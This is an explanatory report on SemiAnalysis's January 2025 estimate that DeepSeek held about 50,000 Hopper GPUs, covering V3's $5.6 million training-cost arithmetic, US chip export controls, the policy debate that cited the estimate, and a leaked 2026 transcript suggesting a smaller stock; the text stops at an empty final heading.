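# SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper GPUs

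## What SemiAnalysis estimated and what the $5.6 million measured

On 31 January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm led by Dylan Patel, published an estimate that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, the generation Nvidia launched in 2022. GPUs are processors that do many calculations in parallel, and AI companies use thousands of them to train and run their models. SemiAnalysis put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. For the previous week, newspapers and investors had been repeating $5.6 million as the price of DeepSeek's V3 model. The two figures are compatible because the $5.6 million is the rental value of a single training run, while the $1.6 billion is an estimate of what it cost to buy all the machines. But they gave readers opposite impressions of DeepSeek's spending, and people on every side of the debate over US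 export controls (the rules that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022) soon began citing the larger one.

### DeepSeek and the shock of January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund founded in 2015 that used AI in its trading. High-Flyer bought GPUs early and in bulk. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, cites a count of at most five companies in China with more than 10,000 GPUs, including High-Flyer. The fund announced its move into language models in May 2023 and that summer set up DeepSeek as a separate company, which it funded without outside investors. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were.

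DeepSeek released V3 at Christmas 2024 and R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model. In a sell-off on Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors worried that if a Chinese firm could match American models for $6 million, the American firms might need far fewer GPUs.

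Some coverage attached the figure to the wrong model. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reported that the company had made R1 for under $6 million. DeepSeek had published that cost for V3, the base model it built R1 on, and gave no computing figure for R1.

### Which chips China could buy, and when

Chinese companies could never order the H100, the main Hopper chip, from Nvidia without a US export licence. Nvidia could freely sell China the A100, its main AI chip of the previous generation, until August 2022. On 26 August the US government told the company that it would need a licence for any further exports of A100s to China. The same requirement covered the H100, which was not yet on the market, according to the securities filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. General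 rules followed on 7 October 2022.

Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the H100's computing power but slower links between chips. It sold the H800 in China until October 2023, when a second round of rules barred both the H800 and the A800, a similar adaptation of the A100. Sherwood News noted that DeepSeek appears to have bought its H800s in that short period. Nvidia then introduced the H20, cutting the computing power heavily but not the link speed or memory. In January 2025 the H20 was the only Hopper chip that could still legally be sold to Chinese AI companies, though US officials were already considering curbs on it.

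### The $5.6 million

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Each training step therefore takes much less computation than the model's full size would suggest. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and measured the work in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

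Their technical report, which Ben Thompson quotes at length in his newsletter Stratechery, gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The rest is multiplication and addition:

- Pre-training, the main run: 14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours
- Extending the length of text that the model can handle: 119,000 GPU-hours
- Post-training, which tunes the model's answers: 5,000 GPU-hours
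- Total: 2,788,000 GPU-hours, at $2 each, or $5,576,000

The $2 rate is an assumed rental price for an H800. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it did not pay anyone $5.6 million to rent the GPUs. The pre-training GPU-hours work out to about 54 days on 2,048 GPUs, which fits the engineers' statement that pre-training took less than two months.

Thompson thought anyone who had followed V3's design ought to find the reported 2.8 million GPU-hours believable for a model this good. He estimated about 333 billion operations per token, or roughly 4.9 × 10²⁴ over the whole training set, which 2,048 H800s would finish in about two weeks at their theoretical 8-bit peak. The real run took nearly four times as long, which was more than enough time even though no large cluster gets close to that peak. The general scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give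 a similar figure, about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's shape. The paper's dollar estimate differs more from the reported one, $2.9 million against $5.6 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper computing. These checks test plausibility and can't prove what happened in DeepSeek's data centre, but they leave little reason to suspect a much bigger run than the published one.

DeepSeek's engineers wrote that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, and not the earlier research or the "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. Because it is a rental price for one run, it also excludes salaries, the cost of serving the model to users, and the cost of buying the machines. At about $30,000 per GPU, buying the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million, more than ten times the quoted figure.

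Gavin Baker, an investor whom McKenna quotes, said in the week of the crash that a $6 million run can produce such a model if the lab has already spent hundreds of millions on research and has much larger clusters to work with. The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of another lab's single run. SemiAnalysis compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said had cost tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, V3 was cheaper to train, though not by the factor of hundreds that some headlines implied.

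### The 50,000 GPUs and the $1.6 billion

The estimate takes up only a few sentences of the SemiAnalysis post, *DeepSeek Debates*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 each of H800s and H100s, and that it had "orders for many more H20's". That leaves about 30,000 H20s, the number listed in Heise's *DeepSeek*, a German news report on the post. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, bought in 2021, bring the total to about 60,000 GPUs.

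| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 10,000 | never |
| H800 | about 10,000 | until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 30,000 | still on sale in January 2025 |
| A100 (not a Hopper chip) | 10,000 | until August 2022 |

The post's claim was weaker than the retelling. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the GPUs. They said that it shared them with High-Flyer, and that the GPUs were in several places and were used for research and running models as well as training. The post also mentioned "orders" for H20s, which may not have been delivered yet, and the public text doesn't make clear how many of the 30,000 were already installed. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* nonetheless said that the company "has a fleet of" 50,000 Hoppers.

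The post puts capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, but the sentence with the second figure doesn't state a period. Power, space and upkeep for an H100 cost something like $4,000 a year, so $944 million looks like about four years of running costs for 60,000 GPUs. This is certainly in addition to the capital spending. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) wrongly described much of the capital spending as going on operation and maintenance.

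The post also contains a more cautious number. Patel and colleagues were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025) presented that minimum as a maximum in its headline.

The capex total seems to have changed soon after publication. Deccan Herald reported it as $1.3 billion on 1 February, but the figure in SemiAnalysis's post is now $1.6 billion. The free part of the post doesn't mention a revision.

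According to Heise, the $1.6 billion covers servers for all 60,000 GPUs, including the A100s, so it doesn't quite match the count of 50,000 Hoppers it is often cited with. Spread over all 60,000, it comes to about $27,000 per GPU.

SemiAnalysis barely explains in the free part of the post how it arrived at its estimates. It gives no purchase records, named suppliers or margin of error. For detail, it refers readers to the Accelerator Model, a dataset it sells to subscribers. The section on export controls, where Patel and colleagues promised to explain how DeepSeek had obtained such a large cluster, is also behind the paywall.

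Readers without a subscription can see only indirect evidence for the estimate. DeepSeek advertised jobs with access to tens of thousands of GPUs, but that would also be true of a stock less than half the size. SemiAnalysis also suggests that the R1 paper left out a computing figure because it would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public account implied. That is possible, but leading labs often keep such figures private, and the omission doesn't show whether the stock was 20,000 or 50,000. SemiAnalysis may well have had good evidence from the supply chain, but outsiders had to accept the number largely on the firm's reputation.

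### Where the number came from

The 50,000 figure was at least two months old when the post appeared. In November 2024 Patel wrote on X that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs", which Stratechery later linked to and quoted. By the end of 2024 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had cited the figure as Patel's "best guess", next to the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek publicly acknowledged. The post of 31 January therefore added a breakdown by chip and a cost to Patel's earlier total, but it was not a second, independent count.

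Most people heard a different version of the number. In the week before the crash, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that his understanding was that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s". He said the company couldn't talk about them because they breached the export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Wang gave no source. Thompson guessed that he was repeating Patel's remark with "Hopper" changed to "H100", and Heise suggested the same confusion. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is the most likely explanation because the numbers match.

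SemiAnalysis corrected Wang without naming him, writing that 50,000 Hoppers are "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". If Wang was right, Nvidia had never been free to sell any of the 50,000 chips to China. By SemiAnalysis's breakdown, that was true of about 10,000, and the other 40,000 were models that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the export rules.

### What 50,000 Hoppers amount to

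The breakdown also changes how much computing power the number stands for. A common way to compare mixed stocks is the H100-equivalent: the number of H100s that would have the same peak computing power. At 16-bit precision, a standard format for training, an H100 peaks at about 989 teraflops (trillion operations per second). Nvidia's data sheet prints a figure twice as high, which relies on a shortcut called sparsity that most training runs don't use. The H800 matches the H100. The H20 reaches about 148 teraflops, or 15 percent of an H100. So:

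- 10,000 H100s count as 10,000
- 10,000 H800s count as 10,000
- 30,000 H20s count as 30,000 × 148/989, or about 4,500

The total is about 24,500 H100-equivalents, slightly less than half what Wang's version implied. The H20s make up three-fifths of the chips but less than a fifth of the computing power. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, at 312 teraflops each, would add about 3,200 H100-equivalents. With this mix of chips, the 50,000 Hoppers have about eight times the computing power of the A100s, whereas ChinaTalk said they meant "orders of magnitude" more.

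Peak computing power slightly overstates the H800's performance, because its slower links slow it down when thousands of chips work on one model. Stratechery explained that DeepSeek's engineers dedicated 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to managing traffic between chips.

The error for the H20 is in the opposite direction and much larger. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to fetch the model's active parameters and stored data about the conversation so far from memory. The calculations are fairly light, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed, and the H20 has more of it than the standard H100. Heise lists the H20 with 96 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and about 3.35 terabytes per second. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing power, the 30,000 H20s are equivalent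 to nearly 36,000 H100s, and the whole Hopper stock to about 56,000.

The lower total is the better guide to how large a model DeepSeek could have trained from scratch, and the higher total is the better guide to how many users it could have served. For training reasoning models such as R1, the better guide is somewhere between the two, because that training involves generating enormous numbers of trial solutions, which suits the H20.

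## How the estimate was used in the argument over export controls

A stock of 50,000 Hoppers can support almost any view of the export controls, depending on when DeepSeek got the chips and from whom. In the first half of 2025, some people took the figure to mean that the controls worked slowly, and others took it to mean that Chinese firms were evading them. Those who thought the controls had backfired mostly preferred the smaller figures, 2,048 GPUs and $5.6 million. Nvidia said publicly that DeepSeek's work could be done without banned chips.

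### The controls work, but with a delay

SemiAnalysis itself attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster to delays in the rules, writing that "the lag in export controls is the key". This inference depends on the mix of chips. If four-fifths of the Hoppers were H800s and H20s, DeepSeek could have bought most of its stock lawfully, before the rules covered those chips. The size of the stock would then show how much a company can buy before a rule takes effect, but very little about what the rule does afterwards.

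Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, published the best-known version of the argument two days before the post. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he repeated the reports of 50,000 Hoppers but warned that "we can't be certain it is true". He guessed that this many chips would have cost about $1 billion and was within a factor of two or three of what the major US AI companies had. He wrote that V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older at a lower cost, roughly as expected from the steady fall in training costs.

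Amodei's guess implies that the big American companies had 100,000 to 150,000 chips each. If those were H100s, each company had four to six times DeepSeek's 24,500 H100-equivalents, so counting chips probably made the two sides look closer than they were.

Amodei's case for the controls was mostly about the future. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. 50,000 chips are at most a few percent of that number, so controls that let them through could still determine who builds such AI. One commenter under *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum post that reproduces parts of the essay, objected that China could simply steal the first such models. Another replied that China probably still wouldn't have enough chips to compete in running them.

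Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave the most detailed explanation of the delay in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025. The October 2022 rule caught only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Officials assumed that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, because designing a new chip for one market normally takes years. They didn't realise that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Nvidia builds tiny fuses into its chips to work around manufacturing defects, and it turned the A100 into the A800 by blowing some of these fuses to slow the chip's links. The H800 needed only a minor redesign.

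Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year to that point exceeded $9 billion, though some of those sales were of other kinds of chip.

Allen used SemiAnalysis's count but stated it slightly more strongly than the firm did. He wrote that SemiAnalysis claimed to have evidence of "at least" 10,000 H100s, while in the free part of its post the firm wrote that it believed there were "about 10,000". Delay can't explain how DeepSeek got H100s, and Allen treated them as a possible sign of smuggling, which his industry sources said was happening on a large scale by early 2024.

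Allen also argued that the controls were already hurting DeepSeek. After R1's release, the service suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was a far more likely cause. If he was right, either demand was enormous or many of the 30,000 H20s, which are well suited to serving users, had not yet arrived.

### The controls leaked

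Alexandr Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s was the most extreme version of this view. Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's nominee to run the Commerce Department, which administers the controls, was nearly as sweeping at his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025. He told senators that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and "found their ways around it", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). He added that "it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it", according to a transcript from the Office of Senator John Curtis, and proposed backing export controls with tariffs. In these remarks, Lutnick did not give a number of chips or distinguish buying H800s while they were on sale from smuggling H100s.

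Senators Warren and Hawley (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, did make that distinction in a letter to Lutnick five days later. They called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and mainly blamed the year in which Nvidia could still sell the H800, a delay they attributed to industry lobbying. They also blamed brokers in Singapore and elsewhere who passed H100s on to China. Allen's account of the H800 is nearly the same, though he described a flaw that the government had since partly fixed, and he also wanted tighter rules. The senators' letter mentions only "a large cache" of chips.

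The House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) cited the estimate in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025. The committee wrote that SemiAnalysis had estimated "at least 60,000 Nvidia chips", a total that includes the A100s. The words "at least" don't appear in the free part of the SemiAnalysis post. Both footnotes to the count cite only that post, so the report adds no independent evidence for it. The committee also listed all 30,000 H20s as chips that DeepSeek probably had already, with thousands more on order.

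According to the committee's summary, DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted from export". This is accurate, but "currently" is easy to misread. By the day of publication, all four models needed a licence, but only the H100 had always needed one.

The press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), used even looser wording. Under the label "Illicit Chip Procurement", it put the stock at "over 60,000" chips, "which may have been obtained in circumvention of U.S. export controls". That wording casts suspicion even on the A100s, which High-Flyer had bought before any controls existed. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee also asked Nvidia for information on its customers in 11 Asian countries.

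In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department that April, Anthropic also cited the SemiAnalysis post when it wrote that leading Chinese labs had been "forced to stockpile and smuggle" American chips. The free part of the post supports the claim about stockpiling but doesn't mention smuggling.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, cited the same post to make nearly the opposite point. In *The H20 Problem*, also from April, IFP's analysts wrote that the vast majority of DeepSeek's chips were H800s and H20s, "which we sold freely to Chinese firms". They wanted tighter controls because so much of the buying had been legal.

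### The controls failed, or made DeepSeek more efficient

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on the day of Lutnick's hearing, argued that rules meant to slow China's AI "may actually be accelerating it". Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, wrote that by limiting China's access to chips the US had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". The reasoning is that the controls made chips scarce, so DeepSeek's engineers had to economise, and they built a model close to the American ones for $5.6 million.

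The 50,000 figure weakens the claim that a shortage of chips drove DeepSeek to innovate. The 2,048 GPUs that trained V3 would be about 4 percent of such a stock, and a company with $1.6 billion of servers does not obviously lack resources.

The best reply is that a larger stock doesn't change how little computing the final training run took. DeepSeek's engineers also worked hard to get around the H800's slow links, and would have had little reason to if they could have used H100s throughout. Allen accepted that the controls had steered DeepSeek towards this kind of efficiency. The estimate weakens the claim that the controls spurred efficiency but supports the claim that they failed, since DeepSeek would have built up 50,000 Hoppers while they were in force. The same people often make both claims.

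A later document adds little to the efficiency argument, though it seems to support it. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to Lutnick about internal Nvidia records on the company's technical help to DeepSeek. According to one record, V3's full training took "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours", which Moolenaar said was less than US developers typically need. But the sentence he quoted appears word for word in DeepSeek's own technical report, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it from there.

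Allen had three objections to the idea that the controls had backfired. First, every leading lab, American or Chinese, was already trying to cut computing costs, and High-Flyer had been doing so before the controls began. Second, people who made this argument were ignoring how far ahead China might be without the controls. He said the largest cluster in the world at the time, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s, about eight times the computing power of DeepSeek's estimated Hopper stock. Third, Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so each one sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually an American one.

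The last objection holds only while chips are scarce. Later in 2025, Nvidia denied that making H20s affected its supply of H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100 H200 GPUs are not sold out*.

Allen also cited Liang Wenfeng's estimate that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same result, and attributed the whole difference to the H800. In the version of the estimate that Anthropic quotes, the increase from two to four times comes from less efficient use of data, which chip controls don't explain.

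Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thought the controls had failed in a different way. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters in Taiwan on 21 May 2025, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and he said the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Huang had a commercial interest in this view, but it may still be right.

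DeepSeek is a poor example of a Chinese company turning to Chinese chips, because every chip in the SemiAnalysis estimate is Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had announced partnerships with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, but that very little had come of them so far.

### Nothing unlawful was shown

Nvidia responded to Wang's claim on 27 January 2025, during the sell-off. In a statement that Saleem printed in full in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*, Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Nvidia said the work showed how developers could create new models with that technique, using "widely-available models and compute that is fully export control compliant".

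Saleem's headline presented this sentence from Nvidia's statement as a finding about DeepSeek's hardware. The sentence is about what the technique makes possible, and it only implies that DeepSeek's own chips were lawful. It doesn't give the number of chips or their models. Nvidia knew which customers it had sold to, but its sales records couldn't show where every resold chip ended up. The statement also came four days before SemiAnalysis published its breakdown, so it wasn't a response to the specific claim about 10,000 H100s.

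In early 2025, it was hard to argue that the public evidence proved DeepSeek had broken export controls. That evidence consisted of an estimate, an unsourced remark on television and unproven reports of smuggling. DeepSeek might even have used H100s lawfully. Patel and colleagues wrote of "access to" chips, which could include renting them abroad, and the House committee asked for new controls on remote access, presumably because it thought the existing rules didn't cover it.

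### The fight over the H20

The H20 was the only Hopper chip that Washington could still restrict. Warren and Hawley, the House committee and IFP all asked it to do so. IFP was mainly concerned about reported orders worth $16 billion from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Those orders amounted to about 1.3 million chips, more than forty times DeepSeek's estimated 30,000. IFP's analysts wrote that the H20 was about 20 percent faster than the H100 at running models.

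IFP argued that the government could stop the orders under an existing rule, which forbade exports of such chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". The rule defined a supercomputer as 200 petaflops (200,000 teraflops) of single-precision computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. At 74 teraflops each, about 2,700 H20s would reach that limit. The 74-teraflop figure is for a reduced-precision format. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 teraflops, it would take about 4,500. IFP thought that DeepSeek's V3 cluster had probably broken the same rule. If so, DeepSeek could have bought H800s while they were on open sale and still used them in a way the rule forbade.

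The government restricted the H20 on 15 April, the day before the House committee published its report, according to FDD's *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025). Nvidia now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and it wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion. According to a note that IFP added to its article, Nvidia disclosed that the reason for the restriction was the supercomputer rule. That reason concerns what Chinese buyers might build with H20s and doesn't depend on how many DeepSeek had.

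Three months later the administration changed course. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences, and it applied to resume sales. Moolenaar objected that the H20, "according to our bipartisan investigation, played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek (Wccftech). But the only evidence in his committee's report that DeepSeek had any H20s was the SemiAnalysis estimate. The administration also asked Nvidia for 15 percent of its revenue from chip sales to China. Chinese officials questioned whether the H20 contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. By October Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero (Ma 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

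In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for licensed sales of the H200, a Hopper chip with the H100's computing power and more memory. Moolenaar again brought up DeepSeek, this time over the Chinese military's use of its models. Lutnick, who a year earlier had wanted China to "stop using our tools to compete with us", was now defending the licences. He told a hearing in February that Nvidia "must live with" their terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). In April he told senators that the US was "not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance", according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026).

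Members of Congress kept citing DeepSeek's chips throughout the dispute, but there is little sign that the estimated stock decided what the administration did.

### The two facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how many chips DeepSeek had and whether it got them lawfully. If it had far fewer than 50,000 Hoppers, the argument that scarcity made it efficient is stronger, and there are fewer chips for delay or smuggling to explain. If the total is about right and nearly all the chips were H800s and H20s bought while they were on sale, Allen and SemiAnalysis are right about the delay. The case for evasion rests mainly on the 10,000 H100s, which make up a fifth of the estimated Hoppers but about two-fifths of their computing power.

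## Did DeepSeek have 50,000 Hopper GPUs?

DeepSeek probably had well under 50,000 Hopper GPUs installed in January 2025, and less than half the computing power that SemiAnalysis's breakdown implied. The main evidence is a leaked transcript from May 2026, in which Liang Wenfeng tells investors that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips and that most of them had only just arrived. DeepSeek has not authenticated the transcript, and the number is Liang's own. But it fits the little DeepSeek published about its hardware in 2025, and the obvious ways of reconciling it with SemiAnalysis's estimate explain only part of the difference.

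### Doubts in early 2025

On 26 January 2025, five days before the SemiAnalysis post, dozens of AI researchers and investors met privately in China to discuss DeepSeek. The summary they published appears in English in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*. They said DeepSeek definitely had fewer than the 50,000 GPUs Alexandr Wang had claimed. Based on public information, they estimated that it had around 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s.

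That comes to about 6,200 H100-equivalents, compared with about 27,700 for the SemiAnalysis estimate including the A100s. The low count also has problems. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so a stock of 3,000 would have left fewer than 1,000 for all its other work on Hoppers. The participants also argued that DeepSeek must have had a limited number of chips because it took compliance seriously and so had bought none unlawfully. But DeepSeek could still legally buy H20s in January 2025, and the summary doesn't mention them.

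After SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion, sceptics asked how High-Flyer could have paid for them out of its fees. The fund managed about $8 billion. A hedge fund of that size charging the traditional 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits would collect $320 million in a year with a 10 percent return. The servers would have cost five years of that income, before salaries or tax, and DeepSeek was less than two years old.

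This is a reasonable objection to the full $1.6 billion, but High-Flyer's owners could also have used their own capital or borrowed. High-Flyer had bought the A100s in 2021, and DeepSeek may not yet have paid for H20s that were still on order. The objection is also weak against SemiAnalysis's more cautious statement that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, since $500 million is less than two years of fees at those rates.

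Liang's later wealth weakens the objection a little further. In 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time, in a round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, according to a Chinese report translated by the China newsletter Sinocism (2026). That is about $3 billion, nearly twice the supposed cost of the servers. But DeepSeek would have bought most of its H100s and H800s in 2023 or 2024, and Liang's wealth in 2026 doesn't show what he or High-Flyer could afford then. He may have made much of the money since, or borrowed it.

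In February 2025, University of Virginia researchers called the reports of 50,000 Hopper purchases "unsubstantiated" in NSDPI's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy*. They cited another writer's article for those reports, rather than the SemiAnalysis post, and wrote only that High-Flyer had bought an "unknown number" of H800s. "Unsubstantiated" was a fair description of the public evidence, but the researchers gave no reason to think 50,000 was too high. They also wrote that V3 ran mainly on A100s, which contradicts DeepSeek's own technical report, so their paper is weak evidence about the hardware.

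### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek published some figures of its own in 2025, each for a particular job. In February it published figures on the economics of running its models for customers. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports average revenue of $562,027 a day and a profit margin of 545 percent. A margin above 100 percent must be profit as a share of cost, so the cost was about $87,000 a day. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek had used for V3, this would pay for about 1,800 GPUs running around the clock.

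The figure counts only GPUs that were serving users. It excludes any used for training, experiments or High-Flyer's trading, and any sitting idle, so it is a minimum for the total stock.

Still, 1,800 GPUs is a small number for a company that supposedly had 30,000 H20s, which are particularly good at this kind of work. Even at half the assumed rental price, the same daily cost would cover only about 3,600. Earlier that month, DeepSeek had stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts because it was short of server capacity. If tens of thousands of H20s had been ready, it would probably have used more of them. The most likely explanation is that most of the H20s had not arrived.

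In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers published their R1 paper in *Nature*. It reportedly listed 512 H800s and a cost of $294,000, computing figures that had been missing in January. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 GPU-hours, which is about 12 days on 512 GPUs and about 5 percent of the GPU-hours used for V3.

The figure doesn't support the suggestion by Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek left it out to hide how many GPUs it had. But like V3's $5.6 million, it presumably covers only the final training and not the earlier experiments. A company with either 3,000 H800s or 50,000 Hoppers could have done everything described in these disclosures.

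### The leaked transcript

In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors in an online meeting, and two months later a transcript began circulating in China. In the full version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, he says that the main difference between DeepSeek and its American competitors is resources, and that DeepSeek doesn't have many chips. He puts its stock at "about 20,000" in "H-equivalents" (H等效) and says that most of these had arrived in the past month or two. He also says that the company's total computing power was fairly small the year before, and that it is now expanding very aggressively, with large deliveries still to come, nearly all from Nvidia.

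There is good reason to think the meeting took place and the transcript is broadly genuine. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May, long before the leak, that Liang had told investors he would put research ahead of commercialisation, a main theme of the transcript. After the leak, 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for National Business Daily that an institution which had invested in DeepSeek had confirmed the meeting and called the contents authentic. ChinaTalk wrote that Liang was so angry that he paused a new funding round and delayed plans to list the company publicly, which also suggests the leak was real.

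However, the investor vouched for the record in general, without specifically confirming the chip count. The full version carries a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of the session, also warned that the speaker had not confirmed the source recording.

Other outlets repeated the 20,000 figure without adding independent evidence. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) printed it in a digest of the leaked file. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* also took it from the record of the meeting.

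The text reads like speech-recognition output and contains obvious mistakes. In one passage, Liang says DeepSeek can't afford to "call" (叫) the largest models. National Business Daily's version has "train" (训), which is clearly what he meant. A similar mistake could have changed a number.

That probably didn't happen to the 20,000, because Liang gives the figure twice within a few sentences and the software would have had to make the same mistake both times. His other hardware figures are also consistent with each other. He says that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, and later that 16,000 of the 950s are worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Both comparisons work out to about four Huawei chips per Nvidia chip.

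Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked this ratio against the chips' specifications and found it reasonable for running models, though he thought training the largest ones would take eight to ten Huawei chips for each GB300. He didn't test the 20,000 figure, but his finding makes it less likely that the software garbled the numbers throughout.

### The two counts in the same unit

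SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hoppers come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, which is not far above Liang's 20,000, but the two figures are for dates 16 months apart. If most of the 20,000 arrived in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before then. It is unlikely to have had more in January 2025, because a company this short of chips had little reason to get rid of any. In the transcript, Liang says that new hardware pays for itself in about ten months and that he would buy as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price.

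| Count | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis estimate, January 2025 | about 24,500 |
| The same estimate without any H20s | 20,000 |
| The same estimate without any H20s or H100s | 10,000 |
| Closed-door discussion, January 2025, H800s only | 3,000 |
| Transcript, before the deliveries of spring 2026 | under 10,000 |
| Transcript, May 2026 | about 20,000 |

The SemiAnalysis and closed-door figures in this table leave out High-Flyer's A100s. Liang may have included them, which would allow for even fewer Hoppers. Or he may have written them off, since he says elsewhere in the meeting that an Nvidia chip should be depreciated over five years, and High-Flyer bought the A100s in 2021.

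Liang doesn't specify which "H" chip he is using as the unit, but it makes no difference whether he meant the H100, H800 or H200. If he meant the H20, 20,000 of them would be equivalent to only about 3,000 H100s, and the conflict with SemiAnalysis would be much worse. If he was counting by memory bandwidth, the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would be equivalent to about 56,000 H100s instead of 24,500, which would also make the conflict worse.

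The transcript doesn't strictly rule out 50,000 Hoppers, because an H20 has so little computing power. DeepSeek could have had 50,000 and still been below 10,000 H100-equivalents if fewer than 3,000 were H100s or H800s and the rest were H20s. But that stock would be very different from the one SemiAnalysis described, and hard to reconcile with a service that ran on only a few thousand GPUs.

### What might explain the difference

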